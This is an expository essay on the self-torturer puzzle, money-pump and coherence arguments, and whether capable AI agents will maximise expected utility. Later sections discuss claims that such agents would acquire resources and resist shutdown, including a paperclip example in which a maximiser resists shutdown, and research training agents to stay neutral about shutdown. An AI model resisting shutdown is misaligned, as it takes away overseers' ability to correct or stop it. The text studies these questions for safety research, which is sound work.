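Portmore defends planning without relying on this prediction. Suppose the self-torturer has reached 50 and has resolved to stop there because he expected the next $10,000 to tempt him. He could reach 51 by accidentally knocking the dial, but he cannot choose to do that. The only other way is to reconsider his resolution because of the very temptation it was meant to defeat, which Portmore considers an improper response to his reasons. Portmore therefore denies that the self-torturer ought to advance, even though he would prefer the result. Yet Portmore accepts that if the self-torturer had a pill that would cause him to advance to 51, he should take it.

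This principle has some intuitive support, and it allows people to change their minds when something relevant changes. But it applies only to someone who has made a resolution. A self-torturer who drifts up to 50 without one breaks no commitment by going to 51, so he needs some other reason to stop. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) finds planning, the most common solution to the puzzle, incomplete.

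### Do neighbouring settings really feel the same?

Other philosophers deny that the self-torturer's situation is possible as Quinn describes it. If he went through the settings in order and no step changed how he felt, he would feel the same at 1,000 as at 0. But he feels no discomfort at 0, and 1,000 is supposed to be excruciating. Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, conclude that at least one step must change how he feels, however small the steps are.

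This does not require unusually fine senses. A meter that shows only whole kilovolts misses most small increases in voltage, but if the voltage keeps rising, the display must change at some point. Two neighbouring settings could also feel the same when the self-torturer switches back and forth between them but feel different in other comparisons. In Voorhoeve and Binmore's example, if 750 comes straight after 0, he reports "great pain" 51 per cent of the time and "very great pain" otherwise. If 751 comes straight after 0, the percentages are reversed.

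Quinn wanted steps so small that even indirect comparisons like these could not reveal them. Tenenbaum and Raffman, who otherwise defend the self-torturer, prove that this is impossible. If the wearer could never tell neighbouring settings apart by comparing each with a third, then any setting that felt the same as setting 1 would also feel the same as setting 2, any that felt the same as setting 2 would feel the same as setting 3, and so on. The wearer then could not tell the first setting from the last.

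Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a proposal from Arntzenius and McCarthy's *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) for detecting the differences in pain between adjacent settings. During a trial period, the wearer tries the settings in various orders and describes each one as "slightly painful", "moderately painful" and so on. He then receives a record of how often he used each description for each setting. If he called one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next one 4 per cent, that is evidence that the next setting is more painful on average. If he cares about pain, he should treat the increase as a reason not to move up, and at some point it will outweigh the money.

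Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how he feels now, and the frequencies don't show that he now feels any difference. This objection is weak if he has to live with the setting for years, because the frequencies then help predict how he will feel on many later occasions. Their stronger objection is that the puzzle doesn't need imperceptible steps, because it also seems reasonable to accept a slight but noticeable increase in pain for a large sum.

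Arntzenius and McCarthy reply that each extra payment matters less as the self-torturer gets richer, so he will eventually refuse one. But by then he may already wish he were back at 0. For example, the agent on the small dial first refuses at 15, although every setting above 10 is worse than 0. Raising the payments as he goes would also keep them attractive for longer.

### When people ignore small differences

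Voorhoeve and Binmore have a psychological explanation for the version with slight but noticeable steps. People often simplify a choice by ignoring any respect in which the options are similar and deciding on the others. The psychologist Amos Tversky used this habit to produce cyclic preferences in experiments. Suppose three job applicants score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience. An employer ignores differences of one point or less and goes by intelligence if two applicants differ by more than that on both scores. The employer prefers the first applicant to the second and the second to the third because of experience, but prefers the third to the first because of intelligence.

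The self-torturer may be doing the same thing. Neighbouring settings differ little in pain but noticeably in money, so he decides by the money alone each time, without asking whether it is worth the extra pain. He considers the pain only when he compares settings that are far apart. Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that this shortcut is often sensible because it saves effort. But when every step on the dial is small, it leads him to ignore the extra pain a thousand times.

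They recommend that he compare each setting with 0 instead, and ask how much money at 0 would be as good as moving to that setting. He might value a move to 11 at $60,000 but be willing to pay up to $50,000 to avoid a move to 749, in which case 11 is better. Each setting gets a single number, so the ranking cannot contain a cycle. He should never value two similar settings one after the other, to avoid slipping back into the shortcut. He can also repeat the exercise from a different starting point, such as 1,000, and see whether the rankings agree.

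Tversky's subjects usually thought they had made a mistake when they learned that their choices formed a cycle. Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt that the self-torturer is in the same position, because people who understand his problem still don't know which preference to change. They also ask what his preferences are supposed to be mistaken about. A shortcut can give the wrong answer only if there is a right one, and his preferences may themselves determine how much pain he should accept for money.

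### Is it a paradox of the heap?

The argument for advancing resembles the *sorites paradox*. A heap of sand seems to remain a heap whenever we remove one grain, but if we apply this principle often enough, we have to call a single grain a heap. Most philosophers reject the principle, even though nobody can say which grain makes the difference. If the self-torturer's reasoning relies on a similar principle, it gives us no reason to accept cyclic preferences.

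Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer's problem is different, because he has to decide at each step whether the money makes up for the extra pain, not find the setting at which pain becomes unbearable. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that this judgment can be vague too. The early steps are clearly worth the money, the last ones clearly are not, and for some in between there is no definite answer. Elson therefore has to accept that it is irrational to move from 999 to 1,000 for $10,000, although the two settings feel the same.

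Asgeirsson denies that the puzzle is a sorites. In the heap argument, our only reason to call the last few grains a heap is that we have repeatedly applied the principle that removing one grain from a heap leaves a heap. But we can consider any single step on the dial by itself and see that advancing is the better choice, because it maximises expected utility.

That last claim goes too far. If u(n) is the utility of stopping at setting n, money included, then the thousand differences between neighbouring settings add up to the difference between the first and the last:

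u(1,000) − u(0) = [u(1) − u(0)] + [u(2) − u(1)] + … + [u(1,000) − u(999)]

The self-torturer prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. If a single utility function ranks the settings, his utility is lower at 1,000 than at 0, so at least one step between them must reduce it. We can check independently that he prefers every step, but we cannot infer that every step raises his utility unless we give up the idea of a single utility function.

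### Vague projects

Tenenbaum and Raffman do give it up. They think the self-torturer has two *vague projects*, making enough money and living relatively free of pain. A vague project has no definite point at which it succeeds or fails. Someone writing a book has to work on it often enough, but she doesn't have to work at any particular minute, and reading one more newspaper article never prevents her from finishing. If she always reads one more, though, she will never write the book. She has acted irrationally over the whole period, although no single choice was irrational.

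On this view, the project of writing the book requires her to work often enough and permits her to work at a given moment even if she would rather do something else. Similarly, the project of a relatively pain-free life permits the self-torturer to stop and requires him to stop before the pain becomes unacceptable. He doesn't need to choose a setting in advance. If he stops anywhere in the acceptable range, he has done all that rationality requires.

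The theory is meant to explain why a choice can be permissible on its own but not as part of a series. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Barry, who has chronic back pain about as bad as the pain at some middle setting on the self-torturer's device. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back worse by an amount he cannot feel. Barry should surely be allowed to take it, even if a self-torturer in the same pain ought to stop. Standard decision theory cannot treat the two cases differently if the outcomes are the same, but their theory can, because it holds that a single injection does not threaten Barry's project of avoiding pain.

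They also argue that the problem arises without any gradual increase in pain. Suppose each cigarette carries the same tiny chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure, and that cigarettes do no cumulative damage. Every choice is then identical, so under standard theory a smoker with stable preferences should either smoke every time or never smoke, unless she is indifferent. Yet someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits seems rational. This example supports their view best if the pleasure is constant, since standard theory can easily explain quitting if the pleasure fades.

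A sceptic can deny that these projects are vague. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, so that less pain is always somewhat better, and that it would be strange for a writer to aim only at a vague level of "good enough". If so, each step up the dial sets the project back slightly, and the self-torturer has to weigh that loss against the money. Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that there is no best trade-off between vague projects. They can tell him to avoid both ends of the dial, but they can't give him a reason to stop at one setting rather than another within the acceptable range. White also considers their account incomplete.

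### Reasonable preferences or mistakes

The puzzle leaves two ways to understand the cycle. On one view, the self-torturer's preferences are rational, but he needs a plan, or a project that extends over time, to keep them from leading him to setting 1,000. On the other, the settings can be ranked consistently by an underlying good made up of money and freedom from pain, and at least one of his preferences between neighbouring settings is mistaken about which has more of that good.

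According to Asgeirsson, Quinn thinks that rational preferences can be cyclic but that "better than" is transitive. So some step must fail to make things better, even though the self-torturer rationally prefers it. This is why his account needs a binding plan.

Those who call the cycle a mistake have to tell Barry to refuse the $100,000 if his pain happens to be at the wrong level. This is hard to accept, but it is less surprising than it looks. If a thousand such injections would together do more harm than the money could make up for, then the average injection does more harm than its share of the money could make up for, and harm can be real even when it is too small to feel. Those who think the preferences are rational have a harder time explaining what is wrong with going one step past a good stopping point, especially for someone who had no plan.

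Voorhoeve and Binmore's procedure offers a partial test. If the self-torturer values the settings from 0 and then from 1,000, and ranks them the same way both times, that is good evidence that he has a stable valuation and fails to follow it when he chooses step by step. If the rankings differ, Voorhoeve and Binmore advise him to decide which judgments he trusts and revise the others until they are all consistent. He would then have consistent preferences, but he might have formed them during the procedure, in which case his earlier choices were not mistakes about a ranking he already had.

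## Will more capable AI agents become coherent?

Some AI safety researchers have turned the money-pump argument into a prediction about machines. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that self-improving AI systems would come to maximise expected utility, because any other system has "vulnerabilities" that cost it resources for no benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, developed the idea in later essays. In its simplest form the argument runs:

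1. If an agent does not maximise expected utility, some series of choices will lead it into a sure loss.
2. Highly capable agents avoid sure losses.
3. So highly capable agents will behave as if they maximise expected utility.

A sure loss here means ending up with something worse, by the agent's own preferences, than it could have had. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent pays one cent to have a switch flipped and another cent to have it flipped back.

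Developers will work hard to make AI systems competent and will keep the systems that do best. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) adds that AI systems will probably help with this work. If giving things up for nothing makes a system less competent, this effort should tend to remove that behavior.

The argument seems to predict how machines that nobody has built yet will behave, from very little information about them. Its supporters often add that utility maximisers would tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown.

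### What the theorems prove

Supporters of the argument often say that "coherence theorems" prove its first premise. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, examined the theorems they cite and found that none of them proves it.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short of premise 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem | An agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | It does not concern losses |
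| Savage's theorem | A similar result, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | It does not concern losses |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns neither losses nor preferences |
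| Complete class theorem | No other policy dominates an agent's policy if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument, since it connects expected utility with avoiding dominated policies. But it applies only to agents that already have complete and transitive preferences, which is much of what the argument is meant to show.

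Gustafsson's money-pump arguments address the axioms directly, but they are not theorems either, because they depend on assumptions about how an agent chooses. They are also meant to show what rationality requires, not which preferences capable machines will have.

Several readers defended the theorems in the comments on Thornley's post. One objected that, whatever one thinks of their assumptions, they are real theorems about agents with a certain kind of coherence, and that completeness seems a reasonable assumption. Another questioned whether anyone held the view Thornley was attacking. This reader argued that a very powerful AI could satisfy every axiom except over one trivial matter that never comes up, and that its lack of a utility function would hardly be important. Thornley answered that he was denying the weaker claim that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility would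 choose a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. To refute that claim, he needed an agent that fails to maximise expected utility but does not choose a dominated strategy in any situation.

### An agent with gaps that never loses

Thornley gives the example of an agent with incomplete preferences. The agent has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and the gap remains when a dollar is added to the egg. The agent holds the egg and a dollar, and can either keep them or exchange them for a choice between the album and the egg alone.

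The agent's preferences allow it to make the exchange and then take the egg, which would leave it a dollar worse off, but they don't require it to. The coffee drinker's preferences did require each step towards his loss.

Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. This rule removes even the chance of a loss. An agent that follows it and gives up the egg and the dollar will then take the album. The agent doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so the rule doesn't make it act against its preferences.

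Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows the offers in advance, uses backward induction and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A. This would force the agent to act against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, so both remaining options would be worse than A. An agent that looked ahead would have seen this and kept A, so the situation never arises.

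Gustafsson has another money pump for incomplete preferences, in which the agent's preferences do compel each step. It relies on his principle of decision-tree separability, which says that a choice should depend only on what can still follow from it. The rule violates this principle because it depends on what the agent has already turned down. That may be a reason to call the agent irrational, but it's no reason to expect that nobody will build such an agent. Thornley (2025) argues in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that an engineer only needs to know whether a machine can make a plan and stick to it, and it plainly can.

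One commenter replied that an agent following the rule will eventually look as if it has complete preferences. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it will always refuse the egg alone, just as an agent that ranked the album higher would. After enough choices, an observer might find no gaps in its preferences. Another commenter, Lucius, argued that decision theory treats agents as black boxes, so an agent that behaves as if its preferences were complete has complete preferences.

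This is a good point about an agent with a long memory, but the gap will return if we restart the agent without any record of its trades. Thornley's own answer was that the argument about AI is meant to predict behaviour, and we can't use it to do that until we say what the agent's preferences are about. An agent that pays to trade ice creams in a circle has lost money for nothing if it cares about flavours, but it may have got exactly what it wanted if it cares about sequences of trades. Once we settle what the options are, we can detect gaps by watching the agent choose.

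Another commenter pointed out that remembering every option one has turned down takes up memory the agent might put to better use, and that a clever enough adversary might not give it the chance to turn anything down. These are real problems in practice, but they do not show that incomplete preferences always expose an agent to a sure loss. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness does succeed when the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour, but he does not argue this in detail.

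### Does every agent already maximise something?

Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, two AI safety researchers, objected in 2018 and 2019 that the argument's conclusion may be empty, because any behaviour is optimal under some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the complete history in which the agent does exactly what it did, and 0 to every other history. Shah's example is an agent that just twitches on the ground. It maximises expected utility if its utility function ranks that exact series of twitches highest.

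Money pumps can be explained away in the same way, since describing the options more finely can make any cycle disappear. In Bales's example, an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple may just have wanted each one when it got it. Bales concludes that we can't predict anything about what an AI will do from knowing that it will maximise expected utility, unless we also know something about its utility function.

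This is compatible with Thornley's claim that some agents maximise no utility function, because the two claims concern different options. If the options are whole histories, every series of actions maximises some utility function, and the argument's conclusion is trivially true. If the options are goods such as fruit or ice cream, the conclusion is not trivial, but someone has to show that the agent's preferences are about those goods. We can't simply rule out preferences over histories, because some ordinary goals are about histories. For example, if a guard's goal is to check a door every hour for a year, no snapshot of the building at the end of the year would show whether she achieved it.

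AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, accepts that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function. It still argues that AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money or points, and that removing their inconsistencies should make them pursue those things more effectively. For example, suppose a system is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. If it becomes more consistent, it will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is very unlikely to start caring strongly about one particular sequence of purchases, or about twitching.

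On this view, agents face some pressure to become coherent, but its strength is unknown. For an agent to reform itself, it would have to notice that its preferences are inconsistent, face a large enough risk of loss to make fixing them worthwhile, see the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. An agent could fail to meet any one of these conditions. Its developers might correct it instead, but they would mainly want its preferences to match their own, and consistency would be a by-product.

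### A theorem about final states

One way to make the conclusion non-trivial is to restrict what the agent's utilities can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a forum post, does this for a very simple world. At each step the agent picks an action, and the current state and the action fully determine the next state. The process ends after a fixed number of steps, and only the final state has any value.

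A policy is optimal if, wherever the agent is, it reaches the best final state still available. The theorem concerns policies that are optimal only if every final state is equally good. For example, suppose there are three states, A, B and C, and the agent has one step left and can reach any of them. The value of finishing in A is v(A).

| Policy | What the values must satisfy | Optimal for any unequal values? |
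|---|---|---|
| Go to A from everywhere | v(A) is at least as high as v(B) and v(C) | Yes, such as 1, 0, 0 |
| Go from A to B, from B to A, and from C to A | v(A) = v(B), and v(C) is no higher | Yes, such as 1, 1, 0 |
| Stay in the same state | v(A) = v(B) = v(C) | No |
| Go from A to B, from B to C, and from C to A | v(A) = v(B) = v(C) | No |

An agent whose policy is to stay in the same state will finish in A if it starts there, even though it could finish in B or C, so A must be at least as good as both. By the same reasoning, B and C must each be at least as good as the other two states. All three states must therefore have equal value. The policy of going round in a circle fails for the same reason, however many steps are left, because the three starting states always lead to three different final states.

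An agent reveals an inconsistent preference between two final states if it sometimes ends in one and sometimes in the other when both were within reach. Any values that fit its policy must then be equal for those two states. The theorem is that the only values that fit a policy are equal across all final states exactly when a chain of these equalities connects all the final states.

This result needs no trader or money pump, and it isn't trivial in the way that Shah and Ngo describe. It assumes that nothing before the final state has value. If we could also reward earlier steps, we could make any policy optimal by giving a large enough reward for each move the agent makes. The post concludes that coherence becomes a substantial requirement when an agent acts now for the sake of distant results.

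The theorem depends heavily on the assumption, though. One commenter objected that coherence theorems normally start from preferences and derive a utility function, whereas this one starts with values on outcomes and an agent trying to maximise them. The theorem also doesn't show that agents failing its test lose anything. For example, an agent with preferential gaps between A, B and C might keep whichever it starts with. That policy fails the test, but the agent never ends up with something it likes less than an alternative it could have had.

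The theorem also assumes a world without uncertainty. Its proof fails if the agent cannot tell which state it is in, as is usually the case for real agents.

### Is full coherence worth its cost?

Bales points out that successful institutions often make no effort to avoid sure losses, which is a difficulty for the claim that capable agents avoid them. For example, a company's three-member board may decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has cyclic preferences, even though each member's own preferences may be transitive. Companies compete fiercely, yet boards still vote this way. Presumably the cycles rarely do much harm, or voting has advantages that make up for it.

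An agent gains little from being immune to money pumps if it will never meet a trader in a position to use one. Anyone who wanted to exploit the agent could often do so in other ways, such as lying to it or using better knowledge of the stock market, and consistent preferences would not protect it against those.

Immunity also has drawbacks. Developers who work on making an agent's preferences consistent have less time to improve, say, its understanding of finance. Exactly maximising expected utility is computationally intractable when an agent distinguishes very many possible states of the world, so real agents can at best approximate it. Bales thinks the drawbacks of complete immunity probably outweigh the benefits.

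He also argues against the first premise, because nobody has produced a money pump for agents that violate the continuity axiom. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million risk, and pay the same penny to avoid a risk a thousand times smaller. This is strange, but it isn't a sure loss, because each payment buys the agent some safety.

According to Bales, the argument supports only the prediction that development will tend to push AI systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, especially in situations they often meet and in those where people could easily exploit them. This is close to Grace's position. The prediction is reasonable, but it is much weaker than the original conclusion and leaves open how closely any particular system will approximate the ideal.

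### Training agents to have gaps

A commenter on Thornley's post challenged him to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained small agents with incomplete preferences, aiming to find a way to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown. An agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs should have no reason to give anything up for a longer one.

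Under their strict behavioural definition, an agent prefers one option to another only if it chooses that option every time. An agent that chose A over B 60 per cent of the time would therefore have no preference between them, whereas the Bradley-Terry model would give A a slightly higher score than B.

In the main example, the agent moves around a small grid containing walls and three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. Each run lasts four steps, but the agent can add four more by entering a square with a button. The most valuable coin it can reach is the 2 in a short run and the 3 in a long run. With an ordinary reward function, where the reward for collecting a coin is the coin's value, the agent learns to press the button almost every time.

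The researchers replaced this with a reward that shrinks when the agent repeats itself. They grouped runs into series of 64. In run number i of a series, collecting a coin of value c earned

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9. Suppose the agent has chosen the long run twice and is now on its third run. Another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short run multiplies it by 0.9 to the power −1, or about 1.11. The agent cannot observe which run it is in or remember what it did before, so it can't simply alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random, with equal chances, and then collect as much as it can in the time available.

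Thornley and colleagues measured both parts of this behaviour. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They trained ten agents with each reward function, each for 131,072 runs.

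Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then tested whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. They trained neural networks on 976 grids, using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 new grids. They also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written descriptions of similar choices.

| Agents | Usefulness | Neutrality |
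|---|---|---|
| Thornley and colleagues, ordinary reward | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| Thornley and colleagues, new reward | 0.900 | 0.995 |
| Cullen and colleagues, new reward, PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Cullen and colleagues, new reward, A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Cullen and colleagues, new reward, language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

In the single grid, a neutrality of 0.995 means the agent split its choices between the two lengths about 54 to 46, and 0.199 means about 97 to 3. The agents with the new reward were nearly as useful as the others. But on unseen grids, Cullen and colleagues found them 11 per cent more useful than agents with the ordinary reward when trained with PPO, and 18 per cent more useful with A2C. They suggest that having to choose at random made the networks less likely to memorise their training grids.

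Random choice could also come from indifference, unless it persists when one option is slightly improved. In one grid, agents reliably chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose at random between the better long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. In another grid, agents chose at random between that short run and the worse long run. If one agent makes all three choices, indifference can't explain both ties, because the agent would then also be indifferent between the two long runs. Bradley-Terry scores can't fit all three choices either, because the two ties require all three runs to have equal scores, which would predict random choice between the long runs.

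But Thornley and colleagues trained a separate agent for each grid, so they inferred this pattern from different agents. Cullen and colleagues' experiments are better evidence that one agent can have such gaps, because they used the same network on many grids with different coins. That network's neutrality was well short of 1, so its choices between lengths were noticeably biased.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the usefulness score compares an agent only with others that chose the same run length, so it doesn't penalize an agent for passing up a longer run in which it could have collected far more. In the main example, an agent that always presses the button collects a coin worth 3, while a neutral agent averages 2.5. A larger prize in the long run could make this gap arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues accept that the total number of coins would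 be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. The neutral agent is no worse off by its own preferences, but a developer who wants coins gets fewer of them and would have a reason to train the gap away.

Even these agents might look like maximisers once they act in the wider world. Thornley argues that every action there leaves some chance of each possible length of time before shutdown, and that under further assumptions, an agent with preference gaps between different lengths will have complete preferences over the gambles it actually faces. It will then act like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when it gets shut down.

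Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10 per cent chance of surviving to make two more, an average of 1.2. If it resists, it makes none now but has a 90 per cent chance of making two later, an average of 1.8. An ordinary maximiser therefore resists. An agent that is neutral about how long it runs compares the totals for each length separately. Allowing shutdown gives it one paperclip rather than none if it is shut down, and three rather than two if it survives, so it allows shutdown. An agent could therefore be coherent over every choice it meets and still not resist shutdown, contrary to what the original argument led people to expect.

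### Why cycles are harder to keep than gaps

An agent with cyclic preferences can also follow Thornley's rule, but the rule protects the agent from being pumped only by making it act against a preference. In the pump that begins with the bill, once the coffee drinker has turned down two lumps, which he prefers to three, he must also refuse three, although he prefers three to what he holds. A resolute plan would put him in the same difficulty. The rule never makes the agent with the egg and the album act against a preference.

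Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, and suspects that they fail without it. This is a serious problem for the argument as a whole, but less serious for the case against cyclic preferences. The coffee drinker has a definite preference at every step of the pump, so gaps elsewhere in his preferences would not protect him from it.

Researchers who train agents to have gaps in their preferences don't expect capable agents to have cyclic preferences. Thornley and colleagues assume that advanced agents won't have cycles, because choosing in a circle would interfere with pursuing goals. Their argument that their agents would allow shutdown relies on this assumption. The prediction that capable agents will avoid cycles is therefore fairly well supported where a cycle would make them lose something they or their developers care about.

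The case for expecting coherence is much weaker for preferences that don't affect reward in training. A maze agent rewarded only for reaching red crosses gains nothing in training from having consistent preferences between blue rings and black diamonds. An agent with cyclic preferences might not even want to remove the cycle from a successor it builds. In an example from Bales, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and considers building a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor would pay to get A rather than C, but the original agent prefers C to A, so it would regard this as paying for something worse.

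The argument gives little reason to expect capable agents to have complete preferences. An agent can keep gaps in its preferences without ever suffering a sure loss, and researchers have trained agents that come close to having such gaps. Whether a capable agent has them will depend largely on what its developers reward. Ordinary training gave the grid agents a strong preference for long runs because long runs earned more reward. A different reward removed most of that preference and left the agents nearly as good at collecting coins in the time they had.

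## Do agents trained by reinforcement learning rank new options consistently?

Brown and Young found that maze agents are largely consistent in choosing between objects that earn them nothing, even though training gives them no reason to be. They trained 298 agents, each to reach either one goal or two goals in succession, such as a blue diamond in the first stage and a red cross in the second. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that was not the goal.

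The goals came in three colours (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). Half of the 24 test objects had at least one feature that no agent had seen in training (green, circle or hollow diamond). In training, the only objects that appeared together in a maze were a goal and its distractor. Each agent then faced all 276 possible pairs of test objects, 100 times each.

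### How well scores predict the choices

Brown and Young tested whether each agent's choices fit Bradley-Terry scores. They divided each agent's 276 pairs into four groups and predicted the choices in each group using scores fitted to the other three. The scores identified the object that the agent favoured in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs. The predicted chance of a choice differed from the observed frequency by 9 percentage points on average.

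If the agents chose at random, the figure would be about 50 per cent, so they clearly have something like a ranking. The errors in the remaining tenth of pairs are harder to explain. Some may be near-ties, although the figure already excludes pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. An agent that is indifferent between two objects will still split 100 episodes at least as unevenly as 55 to 45 more than a third of the time, and no score can predict which object will come out ahead. If a fifth of the counted pairs were such ties, they would account for all the errors. Many pairs also rest on fewer than 100 choices, because the comparison ignores episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

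A few real cycles could also explain the errors. Suppose an agent's 24 objects fall into eight groups of three, with a clear order between the groups and a cycle inside each one. If the agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and we hold out the pair A and B, the other two choices wrongly suggest that it prefers B to A. The scores would mispredict all 24 pairs inside the groups in this way and correctly predict the other 252, for an accuracy of about 91 per cent. So an agent could have every one of its objects in a cycle and still get a slightly higher accuracy than the agents in the experiment. Its cycle probability would be tiny, since only 8 of its 2,024 triples would be cyclic.

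There is no evidence that the agents are like this, and Brown and Young do not report how many triples were cyclic. Their result shows that the choices mostly follow a ranking, but the exceptions may not be harmless noise.

We would expect a consistent ranking if the network in effect gives each object its own value and heads for the object with the higher value. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) gives a similar explanation for networks that learn which of two images ranks higher. If a network assigns each item its own number, the simplest way to fit the training pairs is a single consistent order, and training that favours small weights pushes the network towards it. A network can also memorise pairs one by one. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) includes a task that requires this,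 because its training pairs are deliberately chosen to form a cycle. The maze agents had no such pairs to memorise.

### What shapes the rankings

The agents' rankings depend mainly on which features an object shares with the training goals. To measure this, Brown and Young averaged the scores of all objects with a given feature, such as crosses or red objects.

Shape usually counted for more than colour, but this depended on the shape. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red objects of any shape. An agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects to diamonds, and its preference for diamonds was weak. The cross had the strongest effect of all the features. Black had the weakest effect of the training colours, probably because the maze walls are also black. Agents trained on black goals generalised by shape instead.

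Preferences from the first training stage often lasted through the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value crosses, but it kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds, even though nothing in the second stage rewarded it for going to either.

When the two goals shared a feature, the agent tended to rely on that feature and learned less about the new one. For example, one agent already went to red objects of another shape before it was trained on red crosses. It ended up valuing crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start, and its preference for red grew stronger instead. So the order of the stages matters, because a shape has a larger effect if it belongs to the first goal. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no feature.

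These results bear on whether an agent's objective is the reward it was trained on. The final stage of training rewarded only reaching the red cross, but two agents that learned to reach it could rank the other 23 objects very differently because of what they had learned earlier.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also developed *latent policy gradients*, a method for predicting an agent's preferences without observing any of its choices. It replaces the network's 4.8 million adjustable numbers with ten and simulates how training would change those ten.

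The method describes an object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones that records its colour and shape. The ten adjustable numbers form a second list, w, and the value of the object is

v = φ · Sw

where S is a table of numbers, the *saliency matrix*, that the researchers fit to the data. It determines how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. If the object is alone in a maze, the agent reaches it with probability P = e^v / (1 + e^v).

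Simulated training then changes w in small steps to increase

P + τh(P)

where P is the probability of reaching the current goal and h(P) is its entropy, which is highest when P is one half. Without the second term, the goal's value would keep rising for ever. With it, the value settles at 1/τ. The fitted τ was 0.698, which gives a value of about 1.43 and a probability of about 81 per cent, so the method treats the agents as fairly good at reaching their goals but not perfect.

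If training starts from w₀ and continues until the value settles, the result is

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

This formula describes a geometric projection. Here w is a point in a ten-dimensional space, and the points that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a flat surface. Training moves w to the nearest point on that surface. A second stage moves w from there to the nearest point on the surface for the second goal.

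A simplified version shows how this produces the effects in the experiment. Suppose every feature is equally salient and starts with a value of 0, an object's value is the sum of its two feature values, and training raises the goal's value to 2.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
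| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The blue diamond shares no feature with the red cross, so the second stage leaves the values of blue and diamond unchanged. After training on red diamonds, however, a red cross already has a value of 1 because it is red. The second stage adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross, so the agent values crosses half as much as it would have without the first stage. It values a red diamond at 2.5 and a red cross at 2, so the simplified model predicts that this agent will prefer the goal of the first stage to the goal it was most recently rewarded for reaching.

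The full method fits 57 numbers for all 298 agents: the 55 entries of S, τ, and the starting value of the features. The table compares its predictions with those of several alternatives. The loss measures how far the predicted chances are from the observed frequencies of reaching the first object, the second object or neither. A perfect prediction has a loss of 0.

| Method | Fitted numbers | Loss |
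|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0 | 0.368 |
| Latent policy gradients, last stage only | 57 | 0.204 |
| Latent policy gradients, ignoring the order of stages | 57 | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 57 | 0.151 |
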